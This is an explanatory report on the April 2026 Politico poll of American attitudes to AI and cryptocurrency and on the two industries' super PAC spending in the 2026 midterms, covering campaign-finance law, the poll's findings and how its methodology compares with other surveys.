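# The April 2026 Politico poll on AI and crypto, and the industries' super PACs in the 2026 midterms

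## What are super PACs, and why does it matter what voters think of the industries behind them?

Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Before the 2026 midterm elections, companies and investors in artificial intelligence (AI) and cryptocurrency put tens of millions of dollars into super PACs, which advertised for and against candidates of both parties. On 3 May 2026 the news organisation Politico published a poll on how Americans saw the two industries and the political groups tied to them. *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas* (Doherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reported that many Americans were uneasy with the industries behind the spending, and that this unease created "a possible conflict" for the candidates who benefited from the money.

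Three groups matter most in this report. AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future in August 2025. It wants a single set of light national rules for AI. Its rival, the Public First Action network, wants stricter rules. Fairshake works for the crypto industry.

### Midterms, primaries and safe seats

Americans elect a president every four years. Every two years, they elect all 435 members of the House of Representatives, the lower chamber of Congress, and about a third of the 100 senators. Midterms are the congressional elections halfway through a president's term, when the presidency is not on the ballot. Stanton (2026) points out in *Map Shows Closest House Races as Cook Shifts 19 Seats Toward Democrats* that an unpopular president's party usually loses seats. In 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, Democrats took more than 40 House seats from the Republicans.

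Filling a seat normally takes two elections. Voters first choose a party's candidate in a primary, which each state holds on its own date in the months before the general election. The parties' candidates then face one another in the general election, which fell on 3 November in 2026. States also decide who may vote in a primary. Lopez (2026) reports in *Only a fraction of House seats are competitive* that 17 states fully or partly close theirs to people who have not registered with the party.

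Either side could win a competitive race, while the winner of a safe seat is almost certain beforehand. Forecasters also use grades in between. On the scale in *2026 United States House of Representatives election ratings* (2026), a "tossup" gives neither side an advantage, "lean" marks a significant advantage, "likely" a strong one, and "safe" or "solid" a nearly certain result. Very few House seats looked competitive in the spring of 2026. On the day Politico published its poll, Bloomberg Government's *Control of US House Hinges on Historically Low Number of Seats* (2026) counted 16 tossups and 16 leaning seats in the ratings of the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan newsletter, and treated the outcome in more than 400 others as nearly certain. This was partly because states had redrawn their district maps. Trump had asked Texas for a map with five more seats that could favour Republicans,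 California responded with five for the Democrats, and other states followed.

In a safe seat, the dominant party's primary in effect decides the election. Lopez counted more than 90 per cent of the 2026 congressional races as safe. The Unite America Institute, which has a stake in the figure because it campaigns to open primaries to more voters, calculated that 7 per cent of voters had in effect chosen 87 per cent of the House in 2024. It also found that primary voters are older, wealthier, better educated and more ideologically extreme than the general public. A group with money to spend has good reason to prefer primaries, because there are fewer voters to persuade and they can't choose between candidates by party, which settles most votes in November.

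In New York's 12th congressional district, in the middle of Manhattan, for example, AI groups spent heavily both for and against one candidate in the Democratic primary, the state legislator Alex Bores. The district is a Democratic stronghold and its long-serving representative, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, so the 23 June primary was likely to determine his successor, as WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) observed.

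"Safe" is a forecast, though, and many of the forecasts in 2026 were wrong. Less than two weeks before the election, Cook moved 19 seats towards the Democrats, some of them in districts that Trump had carried by more than ten points. The number of competitive seats also depends on the definition. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats must win 57 out of 77 competitive House seats* reported that, by a broader Cook measure, the new maps had cut the number from 87 to 77, and Democrats needed 57 of those for a majority of 218. Winning all 77 would have given them 238. They finished with about 255, according to an Associated Press estimate cited in Mesa (2026), *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, so about 17 of their seats must have come from outside the group. The AI and crypto committees had chosen their primaries months earlier, when hardly anyone expected Democrats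 to win so many seats.

### How a super PAC works

A group becomes a political committee under federal law once it takes in or spends more than $1,000 in a calendar year. It then has ten days to register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees money in federal elections. According to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, the group declares itself an "independent expenditure-only" committee and lists any affiliated committees. It may not share a bank account with them. Affiliates are common. The same donors can run one super PAC that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans, each under its own name. A lead super PAC, its affiliates and any linked nonprofit together make up a network.

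An ordinary political committee may take no more than $5,000 a year from one person, but a super PAC may take any amount from individuals, companies, trade unions and other committees. Individual donors must be US citizens or permanent residents with a green card (Political Law Briefing, 2026).

The committee spends this money on independent expenditures, which are advertisements, leaflets and other messages that explicitly urge people to elect or defeat a named candidate. It must produce them without cooperating with the candidate, the candidate's campaign or a party, and without any request or suggestion from them. A super PAC may therefore run as many television advertisements praising a candidate as it likes, but it may not send the candidate a cheque or ask the campaign which neighbourhoods need the advertisements, because federal law treats coordinated advertising as a gift to the candidate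 and bars super PACs from making such gifts. This matters for the poll because a candidate cannot refuse a super PAC's help or return the money, which the campaign never had. A candidate who does not want the support can at most disown it in public.

According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee such as a super PAC must report within 48 hours whenever its independent expenditures on a race reach $10,000. In the last 20 days before the vote, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Spending for a candidate and against that candidate's opponent counts towards the same total. These reports cover what the committee spent, but its donors are named in its regular periodic reports, which can come out weeks after an advertisement has run.

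### The rulings of 2010

Two court decisions, nine weeks apart, created this arrangement. The first case arose because Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, wanted to pay cable companies to offer its film about Hillary Clinton free on demand shortly before the 2008 presidential primaries, and federal law barred corporations from funding such broadcasts close to an election. On 21 January 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the ban on independent spending by corporations. The Court reasoned that the government may limit campaign money to prevent corruption, but that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption" because no candidate receives anything. Corporations still may not give to candidates, and the sponsors of election advertising must still identify themselves (FEC, 2010).

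The Court also rejected its reasoning in *Austin v. Michigan State Chamber of Commerce*, a 1990 ruling that had allowed limits on corporate election spending. It had reasoned then that corporate wealth could distort elections while having "little or no correlation to the public's support" for the corporation's ideas, a concern close to the subject of Politico's poll. In 2010, the majority held that a speaker's wealth doesn't justify limiting political speech. Since then, an unpopular industry has been legally free to outspend everyone else, and any check on it has to come from voters.

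The second decision, *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, came from a federal appeals court in Washington on 26 March 2010. SpeechNow wanted to collect donations from individuals and use them only for independent expenditures. The court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, as the Supreme Court had held, then neither can donations to a group that does nothing else. It struck down the limits on donations to SpeechNow but, as the FEC (2010) records, upheld the requirements to register and report, on the ground that the public has an interest in knowing who pays for speech about candidates. *Citizens United* had freed companies to spend, and *SpeechNow* let donors pool unlimited sums in a single committee, which became known as a super PAC.

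A third ruling came on 30 June, in the middle of the 2026 campaign, when the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The ruling applied only to parties and left in place the ban on coordination between super PACs and candidates.

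### A regulator without a quorum, and donors without names

Nobody with the power to punish breaches of that ban was enforcing it in 2026. The FEC has six seats and needs four commissioners to open a case, impose a fine or issue a rule. It had too few from 1 May 2025, and the two who remained could do little beyond publishing reports, according to NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026). Early in the primary season, the commission's chair, Shana Broussard, put the backlog of enforcement matters at 195. By December it had passed 300, and about a third of the cases were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). Greenwood wrote on 7 December, a month after the election, that the Senate would probably confirm two new commissioners that evening. The commission had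 a poor record on coordination even when it had enough members to act. The Campaign Legal Center (2023), a watchdog group that wants tighter rules, said that the laws against coordination "routinely go unenforced".

The commission continued to receive and publish the committees' reports throughout, and it flagged missing data. The 2026 spending totals therefore come from filings that the committees were legally required to make. The commission had no power to determine whether every expenditure was truly independent.

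Nonprofits leave a larger gap in disclosure. Many networks include a nonprofit that can campaign on issues, pay for election advertising or pass money to a super PAC. A nonprofit that spends $10,000 or more on independent expenditures in a race must report them, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*. It generally doesn't have to name its donors unless they gave to fund those advertisements. A super PAC that receives money from a nonprofit lists the nonprofit as the donor, so the original donors may stay unknown. The Campaign Legal Center's *Defending Federal Limits on Corporate Spending in Elections (Citizens United v. FEC)* argues that wealthy donors have used this route extensively since 2010 to hide their identities. Some donors choose to make their gifts public, as the AI company Anthropic did in February 2026 when it announced a gift of $20 million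 to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the network of the same name.

### What the poll put in question

The AI groups' quarrel is largely about federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. New York, for example, requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. A federal law that preempted state AI laws could cancel those requirements, with or without replacing them. Preemption can come with weak or strong national rules, and Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), a repost of Politico's article, mentions lobbyists who would accept strong federal rules in exchange for a ban on state laws.

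In polling, a plurality is the largest share among several answers, and it may be less than half. The 44 per cent of respondents who said AI was developing too quickly were a plurality.

The poll could not show whether an industry that many people distrust can buy political influence, or whether its support harms the candidates it backs. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, told Politico that his party should make the industries' spending an issue in itself. Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, thought that crypto backing would always be a problem for a candidate once people saw it, but that many voters don't judge it until they realise where the money comes from.

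Renacci's condition is hard to meet. A television advertisement has to name its sponsor, but viewers can't tell from names such as Think Big, American Mission, and Jobs and Democracy that the committees in these networks are connected to AI. Voters who do learn of the connection must also care enough to act on it. Pollsters use the term "salience" for how much an issue affects a person's vote, as distinct from the person's opinion on it. For example, someone who wants strict rules for AI might still vote based on the price of groceries.

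Influence may not even depend on winning the race at hand. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, told WYSU that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates who might be thinking of taking a side on AI regulation. If White is right, a network can profit from one well-publicised defeat of an opponent even if that seat hardly matters to legislation. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, called the companies' more aggressive involvement "a real experiment" in whether such money can sway races. The experiment ran from August 2025 to November 2026:

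- **August 2025:** Leading the Future launches.
- **April 2026:** the polling firm Public First, a different organisation from the Public First Action network, carries out the survey for Politico.
- **3 May 2026:** Politico publishes the results, with the primary season under way.
- **23 June 2026:** New York holds its primaries, and Bores finishes second in the 12th district.
- **3 November 2026:** in the general election, Democrats win control of both the House and the Senate.

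## What did the Politico poll ask, and what did people answer?

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,035 American adults from 11 to 14 April 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *Crypto and AI Industries Pour Millions Into Midterms*. The London-based firm surveys Americans for Politico as a continuing project, according to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, so Politico had related results to publish in other articles that spring. The article Doherty and colleagues published on 3 May covered AI, crypto and the influence of interest groups. The table lists the main findings for all adults.

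| Subject | Answer | Share | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI | It is developing too quickly | 44% | No |
| AI's risks and benefits | The risks outweigh the benefits | 43% | No |
| AI and jobs | It will probably eliminate more jobs than it creates | Nearly half | No |
| AI rules | Strict regulation or broad principles | Two-thirds | Yes, as the sum of two answers |
| Crypto as an investment | Not worth the risk, even for high returns | 45% | No |
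| Banks and crypto platforms | Would trust a bank more | 47% | No |
| Buying crypto | Never have and would not consider it | More than half | Yes |
| Special interest groups | They have too much influence | 41% | No |
| Biggest spender in the midterms | Oil and gas groups | 29% | No |

### AI's speed, risks and effect on jobs

Worry was the most common attitude to AI, but less than half the sample expressed it on each of the first three questions. Forty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, and 43 per cent thought its risks were greater than its benefits. Another 33 per cent thought the benefits were greater, and about a quarter took neither side.

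The jobs question asked respondents for a prediction, and nearly half thought AI would probably eliminate more jobs than it creates. Some of the industry's own leaders had made similar forecasts. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), another article on the poll, notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in February 2026 that AI could automate most white-collar work by the middle of 2027. The answers don't show what respondents want done about job losses, since people who expect them may want to slow AI down, want help with retraining, or think the losses are worth accepting.

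The two parties' voters differed very little on the speed of AI. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, 49 per cent said AI was developing too quickly, as did 46 per cent of Trump voters. Both figures are higher than the 44 per cent for all adults, so the share must have been below 44 per cent among respondents who voted for someone else in 2024 or did not vote. If, for example, six in ten respondents had voted for Trump or Harris, in equal numbers, the share among the rest would be about 39 per cent. If more than six in ten had, it would be lower still.

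So voters were somewhat more worried about AI's speed than adults as a whole. Non-voters may have been more likely to answer that they didn't know, so the difference doesn't show that they liked AI.

Politico's article on Republican opinion gives more detail on Trump's voters, although it doesn't date the interviews and may draw on a different round of the poll. Of those voters, 42 per cent thought the risks were greater, 42 per cent thought the benefits were greater, and 16 per cent didn't know. If the two sets of figures are comparable, Trump voters were about as likely as other Americans to think the risks were greater, but more likely to think the benefits were greater and less likely to be undecided.

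The sharper divisions were among Trump's own voters. Of those who do not identify with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement, 51 per cent expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, compared with 42 per cent of those who do.

Respondents also had to choose between putting safe and well-regulated AI first, even if China then moved faster, and putting speed first to beat China, with fewer safeguards. Among non-MAGA Trump voters, 54 per cent chose safety, while MAGA voters split 42 to 42. The White House had made the race with China its main argument for lighter rules, so an even split among the president's most loyal supporters was a weak result for that argument. In the MAGA group, 55 per cent said the Trump administration had done enough to keep the United States in the lead, so the split was not because they thought the government was neglecting the race. By comparison,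 43 per cent of other Trump voters and 26 per cent of Harris voters said the administration had done enough.

### Strict rules, broad principles and who should write them

The two-thirds figure for AI rules is the largest that Politico reported on AI and the easiest to misread, because it combines two answers. Respondents could say that lawmakers should impose strict regulations on the industry, or that they should set broad principles and leave companies to work out the details. Politico's article did not give a separate figure for either answer.

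"Strict regulations" and "broad principles" are quite different policies, and the two AI-funded networks were fighting in large part over that difference. A supporter of Leading the Future could comfortably choose "broad principles", while a supporter of the Public First Action network would be more likely to choose "strict regulations". The total therefore includes people from both camps and can't show which had more public support. Most adults backed strict regulation only if at least three-quarters of the combined group chose it.

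The figure is better evidence on a third position, that government should leave AI alone. Politico's article on Republican opinion reported that only 13 per cent of Trump voters, who might be expected to be the most receptive to deregulation, wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide. About three in four wanted strict regulations or broad principles. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters "are not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome", but he also thought that Americans wanted something moderate and had no wish to "shut the whole thing down". The combined answer covers everything from a loose framework to tough controls, so it fits Ball's view at least as well as it fits a demand for strict rules.

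The poll also asked who should set the rules. Trump voters preferred the federal government to the states by 59 per cent to 24, and Harris voters did so by 51 per cent to 27. Majorities of both groups therefore favoured federal regulation of AI, as Leading the Future does.

These majorities did not endorse federal preemption, though, because the question, as Politico described it, did not mention cancelling existing state laws or the possibility that federal rules would be weaker than those in a respondent's own state. A New Yorker could want Congress to take charge of AI in the hope of a tougher law than New York's. The Public First Action network could cite the same answer in support of strong national rules.

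### Cryptocurrency

The crypto questions in the May article were mostly about what people would do with their own money. A plurality of 45 per cent said investing in crypto was not worth the risk, even if the returns could be high. This was the most common answer among both Trump voters and Harris voters, although Trump's party had generally been friendlier to the industry. 47 per cent trusted a traditional bank more than a crypto platform with their money, while 17 per cent, by Politico's account, said the opposite. More than a third gave neither answer.

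More than half of Americans said they had never bought or traded crypto and would not consider it. This is one of the poll's few majorities, but it concerns a personal financial decision. It doesn't by itself show what people think the law on crypto should be, just as refusing to buy shares in a tobacco company doesn't show what someone thinks the law on tobacco should be.

On 13 May, Politico published results from a more direct question about policy, the one closest to what the industry was asking of Congress. BeInCrypto's *Only 4% of US Voters Care About Crypto at the Ballot Box* reports that 27 per cent supported government action to legitimise crypto as a mainstream financial asset, 31 per cent opposed it, and 42 per cent were neutral or undecided.

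Only 18 per cent of respondents wanted Congress to prioritise rules for crypto, compared with 49 per cent for affordable housing and 36 per cent for protecting consumers from fraud. The figures add up to 103 per cent, so people must have been able to pick more than one priority. The share who would have put crypto first was presumably much smaller than 18 per cent.

Four per cent of Americans said they would take a candidate's position on crypto into account when voting, and some of them may have wanted a candidate who was against it. Among the 19 per cent who had traded crypto, the figure was 7 per cent, or just over 1 per cent of all adults. These results give little support to crypto companies' frequent claim that their customers are a bloc of voters whom politicians would be unwise to offend. But people who don't consider crypto when they vote are also unlikely to punish a candidate for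 ties to the industry.

### Interest groups and their names

A plurality of 41 per cent said special interest groups had too much influence over American politics, while 23 per cent said they had the right amount and 12 per cent too little. Politico suggested that some of the resistance to AI and crypto groups might come from this wider dislike of interest groups' money. Jim Renacci, the former Ohio congressman, called the crypto groups a disruptive force but also "just the latest version of outside money".

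If that is right, a respondent who objects to Leading the Future might object just as much to a super PAC funded by trade unions or oil companies. Better advertising about AI might win over people who dislike the technology, but it would not help the industries with people who dislike the spending.

Most respondents did not know that these groups were among the biggest spenders. When the polling firm asked which kind of group was spending most on the midterms, the most common answer, given by 29 per cent, was the oil and natural gas industry, ahead of AI and technology groups and crypto groups. Politico counted this answer as wrong.

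Few respondents had heard of the committees either. Nine per cent had heard of Leading the Future, the main committee for lighter AI rules, and 3 per cent had heard of Fairshake, the main crypto committee. These were the poll's most lopsided results. By comparison, 48 per cent had heard of the National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun rights, and 36 per cent had heard of the Planned Parenthood Action Fund, which campaigns for access to abortion.

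Leading the Future was only eight months old when the interviews took place. Fairshake was already active in 2024, when one of its affiliates spent more than $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio, according to Politico's article. But Fairshake's affiliates advertise under their own names, so a voter might have seen dozens of their advertisements without ever hearing of Fairshake.

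### Two candidates and their backers

Respondents also chose between hypothetical candidates backed by different campaign groups, knowing what each group wanted. One group wanted looser regulation of AI, and another wanted stricter rules for AI and technology companies. Politico reported that respondents were "much less likely" to choose the candidate whose backers wanted looser rules. Its article gave no percentages, so it is unclear whether the other candidate won a majority or only led among people who were willing to choose.

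A group that campaigned to protect the environment and prevent climate change also did better with respondents than the one favoring "looser regulations". This result is a little harder to interpret as a verdict on AI, because protecting the environment is a familiar, pleasant-sounding cause, while "looser regulations" describes a policy by what it removes. Leading the Future would probably talk instead about a national framework, jobs and competition with China, and a matchup that used its own description might have been closer.

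The matchup also did not test whether voters object to AI money, which funds both Leading the Future and the Public First Action network. Respondents compared two aims and preferred stricter rules. A candidate backed by the Public First Action network could have benefited from that preference while receiving millions of dollars' worth of support from an AI company.

Unlike the matchup, a real ballot normally lists the candidates' names, often with their parties, and has no information about super PACs. The matchup included what each group wanted, which most voters didn't know. It offers some evidence about how people would react to a well-publicised connection between a candidate and one of these groups, but election results are needed to determine whether an AI group's support actually lost any candidate votes.

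### How pluralities became "most Americans"

Politico generally described its figures with care, though some outlets that picked up the story were less careful. Politico called the 44 and 45 per cent results pluralities, and its headline referred to agendas that voters "don't fully support".

Lang (2026), in *Crypto, AI PACs Pour Millions Into 2026 Midterms Amid Voter Distrust*, wrote that most Americans "don't trust either industry", citing the findings that 45 per cent thought crypto investments were not worth the risk and 44 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly. Both figures are below half, and neither question was about trust in an industry. A person could admire the leading AI companies and still want them to slow down, or could trust a crypto exchange to be honest while expecting the price of bitcoin to collapse soon.

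The claim that most people distrust both industries also has an arithmetical problem. Even by this loose standard, only respondents who gave both answers would count as distrusting both. Since 44 per cent gave the AI answer and 45 per cent the crypto answer, at most 44 per cent gave both. The true overlap was almost certainly smaller. It could in theory have been zero, because the two figures add up to less than 100.

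*Poll Finds Americans Skeptical of AI, Crypto Even as Industries Pour Millions* (2026), from the self-described "AI-powered newsroom" Political Bytes, made a different mistake by stating under its headline that two-thirds of Americans supported stricter AI regulations. Further down, it correctly described the figure as support for either strict regulations or broad principles. A reader who stopped at the top would think that a majority supported the Public First Action network's side of the argument, which the published figures don't establish.

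BeInCrypto stayed closer to the original in its report on the May article. It kept the word "plurality" for the figures on AI's risks and on special interests, and warned that results for smaller subgroups have larger margins of error. But it changed "broad principles" to "broad oversight", which sounds more demanding.

The May article reported that more than half of American adults had never bought crypto and wouldn't consider it, and that two-thirds wanted the government to do at least something about AI. Majorities also hadn't heard of the super PACs. On whether AI is moving too fast, whether its risks outweigh its benefits and whether crypto is worth the risk, the worried answer was the most common but fell short of a majority. That is still a poor position for an industry seeking favours from Congress. On AI's risks and benefits, for example, the pessimists led the optimists by ten points,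 which would be a comfortable lead in an election. But many people remain whom either side might persuade.

### What politicians and the industry made of it

Senator Chris Murphy, who has pressed for AI regulation, gave Politico two reasons why Democrats should campaign against the spending: "People do not want AI companies to run them over culturally and economically," and "they don't trust crypto". Answers to the jobs question give some support to his economic claim, and answers to the bank question give some support to his claim about crypto. None of the results Politico reported dealt with culture.

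To follow Murphy's advice, Democrats would first have to do a lot of explaining, because few people had heard of the groups. The advice could also cause trouble for Murphy's own side, since an attack on AI money in general would apply to the Public First Action network as well as to Leading the Future. The matchup results suggest a narrower attack on what Leading the Future wants the money to achieve.

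Jason Thielman, a former executive director of the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, thought the AI industry needed to spend more. Thielman called public opinion "somewhat mixed" and said voters did not yet appreciate the threat to national security if the United States lost the AI race. In this view, the poll results reflected a lack of information, which the industry could correct by continuing to "invest very aggressively" in educating the public and policymakers. Thielman said the crypto groups were trying to stay bipartisan and to find politicians who would champion their issues.

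The large undecided groups in the poll are consistent with opinion still being able to change, as are the results on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. E&E News reported from the same polling project that a majority of Americans supported building data centres in the United States, and that many would accept one in their area even if it raised their electricity bills a little. Many also said they did not know much about them. Views shifted noticeably when the question linked the centres to Trump, a sign that opinion can also move against the industry.

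The China argument itself looks less promising. Trump's voters read it in plain terms in the priorities question, and fewer than half of even the MAGA group agreed with it. Thielman could reply that a long advertising campaign might persuade more people than one survey question. But the White House had already been making the argument for months to an audience inclined to listen.

Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, used the same argument to defend a single national law, saying in a statement that it would stop "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" from harming America's chances in the race with China. Hunt addressed who should make the rules, and majorities of both Trump and Harris voters preferred the federal government. He avoided the question of how strict the national law should be, on which the group was most vulnerable. Fairshake declined to comment.

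## How reliable is the poll, and do other surveys agree with it?

TokenPost reports a margin of error of plus or minus 2.2 percentage points for the poll's sample of 2,035 adults. According to Politico's notes on earlier rounds of the poll, the polling firm interviews people online and weights their answers by age, race, gender, geography and education. These methods are ordinary for a media poll, and the sample was large enough to make the 44 per cent who thought AI was developing too quickly a safe plurality. But most other surveys in 2026 found more worry about AI, with a gap of about 20 points on the speed of its development.

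### The firm and its name

Public First does policy research as well as polling. Its clients have included technology companies such as Google, for which it has written studies of the economic value of the company's products. That is a reason to check whether the poll is biased toward the industry, and it did find less worry than most polls. But in its matchup, the candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules did badly, which is an awkward result for the companies behind Leading the Future.

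In the article that Viral Trends Report reposted, Politico calls the firm independent and mentions no connection with the Public First Action network. The firm is also several years older than the network.

Some coverage got the poll's sponsor wrong. The headline *Fairshake poll finds voters distrust crypto and AI* credited the poll to the crypto super PAC, although the article correctly attributed it to Politico and the polling firm.

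### Opt-in panels and probability panels

Politico didn't explain in its article where the polling firm found its respondents, but an online survey of 2,000 people in four days usually relies on an opt-in panel. People join these panels by signing up with a survey company, often in return for small payments. When a client orders a poll, the company invites members who together resemble the population in age, sex and other traits. YouGov, which polls for the Economist and CBS News, describes its panel as opt-in (YouGov, 2026).

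A pollster builds a probability panel by picking households at random, usually from a list of postal addresses, and trying to persuade residents to join; people can't volunteer. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, uses a panel like this, as does the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center.

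People selected at random can still refuse to take part. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed its probability panel in January, 92 per cent of the members it approached took part, but the response rate was 3 per cent once it included everyone who had turned down an earlier invitation or had since dropped out. Probability pollsters therefore depend on weighting too. AP-NORC adjusts its results for age, gender, region, race, education and how people voted in 2024.

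Weighting can correct only for what the pollster measures, which is a particular problem for opt-in polls about technology. People who sign up to answer questions on a website are probably more at ease with computers than people of the same age and education who never would. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July, 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. An opt-in panel with too few non-users would therefore make Americans look less worried about AI than they are. The distortion could still be small, since replacing non-users with heavy users in a tenth of the sample would lower the share expecting a negative effect by only 2.5 points.

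Careless answers can also distort a poll, mainly where percentages are very small. Only 3 per cent of Politico's respondents, about 60 people, said they had heard of Fairshake. A few dozen people clicking at random could account for much of that, so the true figure may be lower. The fieldwork company behind Wave Polling's *August 7–11, 2026 Poll of U.S. Registered Voters* (2026) removes people who fail attention checks or finish in less than 30 per cent of the median time.

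### What the margin of error covers

Even a perfectly random sample will differ a little from the population by chance. This is sampling error. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to include the true figure in about 95 of every 100 samples. For the 44 per cent who said AI was developing too quickly, *p* is 0.44 and *n* is 2,035, so the square root is 0.011 and the margin is 2.2 points. The true share would then lie between about 42 and 46 per cent. For a majority to hold this view, the true share would have to be more than six points above the poll's figure, nearly three times the margin.

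This calculation assumes that every answer counts equally, but pollsters weight their samples. If a sample contains too few young men, for example, the pollster gives each of them more weight, and the result depends more on a small number of people. Pollsters call the resulting loss of precision the design effect. Wave Polling interviewed 1,591 voters, which would give a margin of 2.5 points in a simple random sample. Its design effect was 1.45, so the weighted sample was as informative as an unweighted one of 1,097 people, and the margin rose to almost 3 points.

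Politico's margin of error of 2.2 points is what the simple formula gives for 2,035 people, so it probably leaves out the design effect. CBS News (2026) stated a margin of 2.7 points for a sample of almost the same size, 2,064 adults. *National Survey of American Adults* (Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, 2026) reports an adjusted margin of 4.05 points for a YouGov survey of 1,000 adults, while the simple formula gives 3.1.

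A more realistic margin for Politico's poll is therefore 2.7 to 3 points. The 44 per cent is still clearly below half. With a 3-point margin, the 47 per cent who trusted a bank more than a crypto platform could be as high as 50 per cent. The "nearly half" who thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates could easily be a majority of the public.

The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection, which an opt-in poll doesn't use. All of these margins are therefore meaningful only if the people on the panel, once weighted, answer much as everyone else would. The margins also exclude any effect of the questions themselves. Fox News (2026) warns readers of its own polls that wording and question order can influence the results.

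### Smaller groups, larger margins

Comparisons between groups are less certain than results for the whole sample. Politico reported that 49 per cent of Harris voters and 46 per cent of Trump voters thought AI was developing too quickly. Its article didn't give the size of either group, but about 700 each is a reasonable assumption. Each figure then has a margin of 3.7 points. The margin for the difference between them is larger, because the two could be wrong in opposite directions:

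1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 700 + 0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 700) = 0.052

The difference between the parties' voters is 3 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points before accounting for weighting, so we can't tell from the poll which party's voters were more worried. Distinguishing a 3-point difference from chance would have required more than 2,100 voters in each group.

The differences among Trump's voters were bigger, but the groups were smaller. If half of the 700 Trump voters identified with the MAGA movement, a difference between them and the other half would have a margin of error of about 7 points, or 9 with a typical design effect. The 12-point gap in the shares choosing safe AI over speed in the race with China would exceed even the larger margin, but the 9-point gap on job losses might not.

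### Is AI moving too fast?

Pew Research Center asked about the speed of AI from 17 to 23 February, seven weeks before Politico did. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of adults thought the pace was too fast, 19 per cent about right and 2 per cent too slow, while 16 per cent were not sure.

*Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reported in May that a poll by the Economist and YouGov had produced an even higher figure of 71 per cent. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that only half of the 1,502 registered voters surveyed in September thought AI was moving too fast. That survey was for a new organisation that Alex Bores had launched after losing his primary in New York. Bores had been one of the AI industry's main targets, and a higher number would have suited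 the organisation better.

Two weeks later, AP-NORC's figure was back in Pew's range. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 27 per cent said "about right".

| Date in 2026 | Survey | Respondents | "Too fast" or "too quickly" |
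|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | Adults | 63% |
| 11–14 April | Politico | 2,035 adults | 44% |
| Published in May | Economist/YouGov, in Tech Newsday | Americans | 71% |
| September | Bores's organisation, in Gold | 1,502 registered voters | Half |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 adults | 64% |

In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked a similar question about speed, but it measured people's expectations, and someone surprised by rapid progress can still welcome it. The survey found that 51 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, while 38 per cent thought it was developing about as fast as expected.

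In September, AP-NORC also found a clear gap between the parties, which Politico's poll had not. 76 per cent of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. The margins of error were 4.3 and 4.7 points for the two groups, so chance can't explain the 22-point difference. The groups are not quite the same as Politico's, because AP-NORC sorted people by the party they identified with or leaned towards, while Politico sorted them by their vote in 2024.

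### Risks, benefits and jobs

Politico's figures were also lower on other subjects. NBC News found in March that 57 per cent thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, 14 points more than in Politico's poll. In the CBS News survey in May, 65 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs available, while 18 per cent expected an increase. Politico asked a slightly different question, whether AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates, but a person who expected one of these outcomes would have little reason to reject the other.

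Overall opinion of AI depends a good deal on whether people can choose a neutral answer. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reported on a Fox News poll taken from 17 to 20 April, just after Politico's. In it, 54 per cent of voters had an unfavourable opinion of AI, 43 per cent had a favourable one, and 2 per cent couldn't say. The Annenberg Public Policy Center offered a middle answer, that AI's positive and negative effects on the country would be equal, and about a third of respondents chose it in each of two surveys. The negative share was below a majority, at 42 per cent in February and March and 39 per cent in June and July, but it was more than twice the positive share both times.

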